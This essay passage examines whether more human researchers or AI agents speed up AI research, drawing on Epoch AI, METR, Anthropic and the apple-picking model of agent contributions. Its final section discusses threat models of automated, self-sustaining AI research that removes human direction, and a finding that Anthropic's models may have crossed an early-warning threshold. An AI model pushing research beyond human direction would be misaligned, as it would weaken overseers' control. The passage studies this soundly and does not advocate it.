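| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

By these estimates, ideas are getting harder to find in software too, but extra effort produces much more improvement there than in the economy as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

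Epoch AI does not consider its results strong evidence that returns are above 1. The standard error for Stockfish is 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. For every other type of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. With a single data point, they couldn't check whether the formula described progress well.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. For Stockfish, the researchers counted tests of proposed changes, which use computing power as well as people's time. For other software, they counted people who had published relevant work, but ideas also come from outside a field. Language models, for instance, use connections that bypass layers, which became popular through image recognition.

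A more serious problem is that computing power was growing throughout. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, the estimates overstate the effect of adding researchers, because they include progress researchers couldn't have made on the old machines. If σ is 1 and computing power has two-thirds of the weight, returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for all research input would be only 0.4 to 0.63 for adding researchers alone.

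Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similar correction. It starts with a best guess of 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the estimates above because it includes new capabilities as well as efficiency. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing. One reason is that each increase in computing power may have made new, easy discoveries possible, since nobody had yet looked for methods that work at the new scale. Without further increases, researchers would have to keep looking for methods at the same scale.

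But better methods also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laboratory halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. The more reliably researchers can make such predictions, the fewer large experiments they need.

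### Whether large advances need large experiments

If researchers can find major innovations with a few chips, thousands of people outside the leading laboratories can look for them. If not, most newcomers can only make small improvements, however talented they are.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances have needed a lot of computing power. He and four colleagues divided well-known methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help both small and large models, while compute-dependent methods help little, or even do harm, until a model is large. Their preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), mainly examined whether restricting exports of advanced chips could slow progress.

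The group tested several methods on a model with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, FlashAttention and RoPE (which encodes each token's position in a text for a Transformer) are compute-independent, and together they made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates from published results that the Transformer gives an efficiency gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He suggests that compute-dependent methods may account for about 99 percent of all gains so far.

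This shows at most that large models benefit more from these methods, not that people needed large models to discover them. The Transformer's inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Barnett added up the computing power in the published experiments behind each innovation on his list. The table compares five of them with Nvidia's H100, a common training chip:

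| Innovation | Hours on one H100 at full speed | Size of the original hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 11 | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 38 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 173 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory between chips | Almost none | 50 |

About half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more computing power than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter, including ZeRO, used almost no computing power in total because their inventors didn't have to train whole models, although some needed many chips at once. By comparison, the final training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million H100 hours.

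Small experiments could also show that the Transformer was worth pursuing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that it was already about eight times as efficient as the older LSTM in very small models. The evidence from multi-query attention, Josephson's other main example, is weak. His group found that it didn't make training more efficient, but its purpose is to save memory when a finished model generates text. Its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, and anyone who knew how much memory a larger model would need could have calculated that the savings would grow.

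Barnett's figures are too low in one respect, because published papers leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that shows a method works at full scale. A researcher may spend a thousand hours on bad ideas before finding a good one in 11 hours. A laboratory also has to decide which of many promising small-scale results deserve a large-scale test, and some of the methods it rejects might have worked.

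The smallest useful experiment is also getting larger. Among innovations that used significant computing power, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold each year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. This fits Josephson's argument that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s may look small to a leading laboratory but are beyond most independent researchers.

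Both could therefore be right about different periods. In 2017 a few people with eight chips could develop a major innovation, and some still can, as the Muon optimizer showed. But a growing share of the remaining ideas may need equipment that most newcomers don't have. The trend could also exaggerate how many chips are needed, because researchers who have more chips tend to use them. Barnett expects that people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

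### Crowding into one topic

Even researchers with enough chips may add little if they all pursue the same ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this is happening in computer science. The study covers 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025.

To measure attention, they picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly papers were spread across keywords each year. It stayed almost flat until 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more concentrated. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent in the same period.

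Lu and colleagues followed 3.7 million authors who had published at least two papers. They labelled each person's work in a given year as AI, systems or theory, and counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81 percent were moves into AI. Many people moved out of AI too. Their moves could have made up as much as 46.19 percent of the total, which would leave a net gain of about 70,000 moves over 36 years. The AI category is also very broad and includes work on QR codes, so most of these people may not have been doing research on large models.

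The study's main claim concerns what happens to ideas after a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues treated every noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in one year and at least ten in the next. They considered an idea dead after three years in which it failed this test. They then fitted the number of living ideas to a curve that ecologists use for animal populations:

N(t) = n + C ÷ (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

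In this curve, n is the number of ideas at the start, s is the speed of growth and m is the year when growth is fastest. The number of ideas levels off at n + C, the carrying capacity. The researchers added a term that lets it fall below this capacity late in each cycle.

The researchers found that AlexNet and the Transformer each raised the ceiling on the number of ideas, but that the number later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. A third decline may have begun since large language models took off in 2022, although the researchers say it is too early to be sure. Structural biology showed a similar pattern after AlphaFold and after a major advance in electron microscopy. Their explanation is that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field, which leaves fewer people developing the unusual ideas that the next breakthrough will need.

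The evidence for this pattern is thin. The curve has six adjustable numbers, including two for the decline, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, provides only about six yearly values, so almost any rise and fall would fit well. The latest downturn could partly reflect missing data, because the study's records end in December 2025 and an idea counts only if enough papers mention it the following year. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning was a major change, but most of the words for it already existed.

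The finding that attention has narrowed is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on this curve. Its effect on progress depends on how hard the popular problems are. Suppose each research team has a one-in-ten chance of solving the problem it chooses:

| | Solved by 100 teams | Solved by 200 teams | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams spread evenly over 100 problems | 10 | 19 | 90% |
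| Teams spread evenly over 20 problems | 8.2 | 13 | 59% |

In the research production function, this crowding would lower λ from about 0.93 to 0.67. The extra teams still help, because five attempts at a hard problem often all fail. If each team had a nine-in-ten chance of success, five teams per problem would almost certainly solve all 20 problems, and doubling the number of teams would add almost nothing.

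Concentration can also be worthwhile if the popular problems are more valuable, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Muon might never have been used to train a trillion-parameter model if several groups hadn't worked on it at once. But a field may stop developing alternatives long before anyone knows whether it will need them. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet made them popular.

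Adding people may even make this worse if the most established researchers decide which work succeeds. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, this rule gave the most prolific authors more influence and made accepted papers closer to their tastes. The simulation had only 100 simulated scientists, and Lu and colleagues chose its settings by hand, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

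### When a larger pool speeds progress

Additional researchers help most when they can test ideas with little computing power, or when the supply of computing power grows with their number. DeepSeek's founder added both researchers and computing power when he hired a team and bought chips for it. A laboratory that hires the same number of people to share its existing cluster gets less from each of them, although it may still gain if they find ways to learn more from small experiments.

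Secrecy leads to more duplicated work. If 25 companies each spend months discovering the same 5 percent gain and none publishes it, the work of 24 adds nothing to what the field can do, though it helps each company keep up. A larger pool of researchers helps the field more if they publish or change jobs often enough to spread what they know.

Suppose that returns to research are 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. By a rough calculation, permanently doubling both researchers and experiment compute would eventually put the field's methods 1.4 × 8, or about 11, months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Doubling only the researchers, with equal weights on researchers and compute, would put them four to six months ahead if σ is between one half and 1, and would not put them ahead at all if σ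 is zero. Progress would speed up at first, then return to its earlier rate as ideas became harder to find. These estimates are probably too high, because some of the progress attributed to researchers in the 1.4 figure came from better chips.

By the same calculation, if σ is 1, losing 20 average people from the roughly 8,000 with experience of large training runs would set the field back by less than a day. Losing a small group could cause a long delay only if its members were far above average.

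## Whether AI systems enlarge the pool of researchers

A laboratory can now add research labour without hiring people by running agents, which are programs built on language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results for hours at a time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is almost four times the middle estimate of how many people have experience with large training runs, although an agent that stops after fixing one bug is hardly comparable to a researcher.

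AI agents may let many more people do research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to take over research gradually, and to first "raise the floor" of everyone's abilities. The middle estimate of the talent pool assumed that a fifth of about 80,000 active researchers could learn large-scale work, given a year and enough chips. If agents raised that share to half by doing the engineering, another 24,000 people could do large-scale research.

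The opposite prediction is that agents will make the few people with good research taste more valuable, because each of them can direct many agents. Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still set the direction, according to The Decoder. Suppose one researcher gets 1 unit of value from each experiment and another gets 3.7. If each runs one experiment a day, the better researcher gets 2.7 more units a day. If agents and enough chips let each run 100 a day, the difference grows to 270 units. The ratio is the same, but the laboratory now loses far more by putting the weaker researcher in charge.

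How much AI agents enlarge the pool of researchers depends largely on whether they can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, as well as do the work of testing them. If they can, anyone who can afford an agent can use its judgment. Otherwise, good research judgment will remain scarce.

### The apple-picking model

Epoch AI applied the model from Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) to human researchers, but Cunningham and Shetty mainly wanted to measure what AI agents contribute when they work alone.

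They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an improvement that somebody could find. People can reach the whole tree, but agents can reach only the lowest part, which holds a share λ of the apples. Both find apples at a rate proportional to the number still within their reach, so picking slows down as the tree empties. The share of apples left is:

λe^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

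Here h is the amount of searching people have done, and a is the amount agents have done. Each is the money spent on searching multiplied by how quickly that money finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low. In a month, a person finds half of all the remaining apples, and an agent finds 90 percent of the remaining low ones:

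| Who picks for a month | Low apples left | High apples left | Apples picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Two people | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| One agent | 6 | 40 | 54 |
| Two agents | 0.6 | 40 | 59.4 |
| One person and one agent | 3 | 20 | 77 |

One agent picks more apples than one person, but a second agent adds only 5.4 apples, while a second person adds 25. The second agent adds so little because both agents can reach only the same 60 apples, and the first has already picked most of them. This result doesn't depend on people having different ideas, since the model's two people are as interchangeable as its two agents and also duplicate some of each other's work. In practice, people with different training may think of different things, which would increase their advantage over two copies of the same agent.

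The best pair is one person and one agent. If a month of work costs the same for either, the laboratory should first pay for about half a month of agent work. At that point, another dollar spent on a person yields as many apples as another dollar spent on agents, and all later money should go to people.

In this model, each new generation of agents can do slightly harder work, quickly finishes what it can and then stops being useful. People keep working at the same proportional rate, so in the example each person still halves the remaining work every month. Most economic models of AI research assume instead that better AI speeds up progress permanently.

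Cunningham and Shetty assume everyone has the same reach, but suppose some people can reach only the low apples. Before an agent starts work, such a person would pick 30 apples in a month, and someone who can reach the whole tree would pick 50. After an agent has worked for a month, the first person would pick 3 and the second 23. The more capable person's advantage would grow from less than twofold to almost eightfold, as the prediction about taste leads us to expect.

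However, the model covers only agents that replace people. An agent can also help a beginner reach apples that neither would reach alone, by explaining unfamiliar code or writing a program that the beginner couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty expect replacement to matter more in the long run but say it isn't clear which effect is larger now. The model also leaves out the shortage of chips and people's ability to direct their search to promising parts of the tree.

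### Shallow and deep improvements

Results from early 2026 fit the model quite well. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and the organisers credit AI systems with helping on four recent ones. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster software library, for a gain of about 1.2 percent, and the other combined two operations on the chip, for about 0.9 percent. The Muon optimizer, which also came out of the contest, saved 21 percent.

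This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they joined after other contestants had found many of the large improvements. But people were still inventing new designs in January 2026, including a different way to arrange the Transformer's attention calculations.

Andrej Karpathy gave an agent one H100 chip and had it improve a small model in trials of about five minutes each. Over two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the model by hand. Many were adjustments to existing settings, and he didn't consider them ground-breaking research.

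His experiment is also evidence that AI systems can enlarge the pool of researchers, since anyone who can rent one chip can do something similar. Large companies use the same approach on much larger systems. Google reported that its AlphaEvolve agent made an important part of the Gemini training code 23 percent faster and recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power through better scheduling.

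How much human work these improvements replace is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could add about as much to an already optimised algorithm as a week of professional labour, but elsewhere they put it at around a month. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so agents can probably find more of the possible improvements now.

### How much of the work agents do

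In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

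Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Overly generous ratings would inflate the results for both months, so the increase is better evidence than the level, provided that Anthropic rated both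 months in the same way.

The index measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. The researchers Owen interviewed said that planning takes little time but matters a great deal, so Claude could lead most tasks while people still make nearly all the decisions that determine whether the research succeeds. The index also doesn't distinguish supervisors who are senior researchers from newcomers who couldn't have done the tasks themselves. It does show that engineering labour is becoming easier to get, which is an assumption behind both predictions.

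OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help is more useful to experienced researchers, who are more likely to notice when it has gone wrong.

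*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that engineering no longer limited these projects. A newcomer who couldn't judge the results might have accepted them.

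### How much faster research goes

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

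The main statistic behind this is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated 1.9-fold ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

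Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. On average, those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Mythos 5.

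A 12-fold gain in labour could produce about a twofold gain in progress if chips limit research. If labour and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half, 12 times as much labour on the same chips gives (2 × 12) ÷ 13, or about 1.85 times the research input. Human review may also limit progress, and The Decoder reports that it had already become the bottleneck for code at Anthropic. If writing code takes 60 percent of a project and agents make it ten times faster, but the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes about 2.2 times as fast. It would be 2.5 times as fast if writing code took no time.

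The staff may also be wrong about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) judged the results of an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording, and earlier research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR's trial in early 2025 had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower.

A follow-up trial produced no reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain the most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. The organisers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

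METR has since tried comparing AI models so that nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot, which randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

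This trial is better evidence than a survey, but it covers one task with an easily measured result. The average speed-up also doesn't show who benefits most. Agents would widen the pool if they helped weak researchers more than strong ones, while the reverse would make taste more valuable. A larger version of the trial could measure this by testing participants' skill beforehand.

The Anthropic results concern people who had already passed a frontier laboratory's selection process. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR heard most of the acceleration came from AI assisting staff rather than working alone. This supports the idea that agents multiply the output of people already inside the laboratories, but it is little evidence about whether someone outside could now do the same work.

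### Whether models have research taste

Most benchmarks can't show whether agents have research taste. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mainly test software engineering rather than producing and prioritising ideas. Models have also improved quickly at reproducing other people's research, but this doesn't require choosing what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 models succeeded on about 20 percent of the tasks in CORE-Bench, which involve rerunning the code behind published papers, and that they had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

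Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that choice directly in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments in response to research questions. Four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig's team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

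Fable 5 scored highest, matching the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the team estimated that another human researcher would agree on 77 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are excellent at general agent tasks. The margin of error for each model is roughly 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them.

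Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 percent of them. If these pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. The team found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

Estimated agreement between researchers reached 77 percent only when the team dropped the close calls. It was 53 percent before the discussions and 68 percent for confident preferences afterwards. If experts disagree this much about ordinary proposals, a laboratory may struggle to identify which of its researchers have the best taste and should direct the agents. The scores are also opinions about proposals, not experimental results, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes be right.

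Models have done better on questions whose answers can be measured. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Anthropic has also tested how well models choose the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the company reported that its best model's choice beat the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

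These are Anthropic's own figures. Choosing a next step takes tactical taste, while choosing between proposals is closer to strategic taste, and models may be learning the tactical kind first. That would help newcomers, who could rely on an agent to run a sensible series of experiments once someone had given them a good problem. People who can find good problems would remain scarce, and TASTE is the best available evidence that models can't yet replace them, at least in safety research.

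### Who gets to use the best agents

Agents can widen the pool only if people outside the leading laboratories can use them. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Of all 25 researchers, twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of chips. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by selling that computing power to customers for less than $1 million.

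Others expected that companies would have to release their models to earn revenue. The sample was small, as only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, but events at Anthropic partly support the expectation of secrecy. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the recent acceleration there. A researcher elsewhere may have a much better assistant than a year ago and still be further behind researchers inside the company. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies also need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up controlling decisions about powerful AI systems.

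### Whether agents will keep needing people

Both predictions assume that people will keep directing research. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who expected that people would eventually become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them.

Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to show when this could work. Each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and those improvements give the next generation a longer reach. Progress can continue without people only if:

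f(λ) × β > 1

In this version, λ is the height agents can reach, f(λ) is how densely apples grow there, and β is how much reach the next generation gains from each apple. Suppose one extra point of reach exposes 2 percent of the tree's apples, and each 1 percent adds 0.6 points to the next generation's reach. A one-point gain then leads to a gain of 1.2 points in the next generation and 1.44 in the one after, so growth accelerates. If each 1 percent adds only 0.4 points, the gains shrink to 0.8 and then 0.64, and progress stalls until people find something new. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't estimate f(λ) or β.

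Anthropic's faster progress doesn't settle whether the condition holds, because people were directing the research. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
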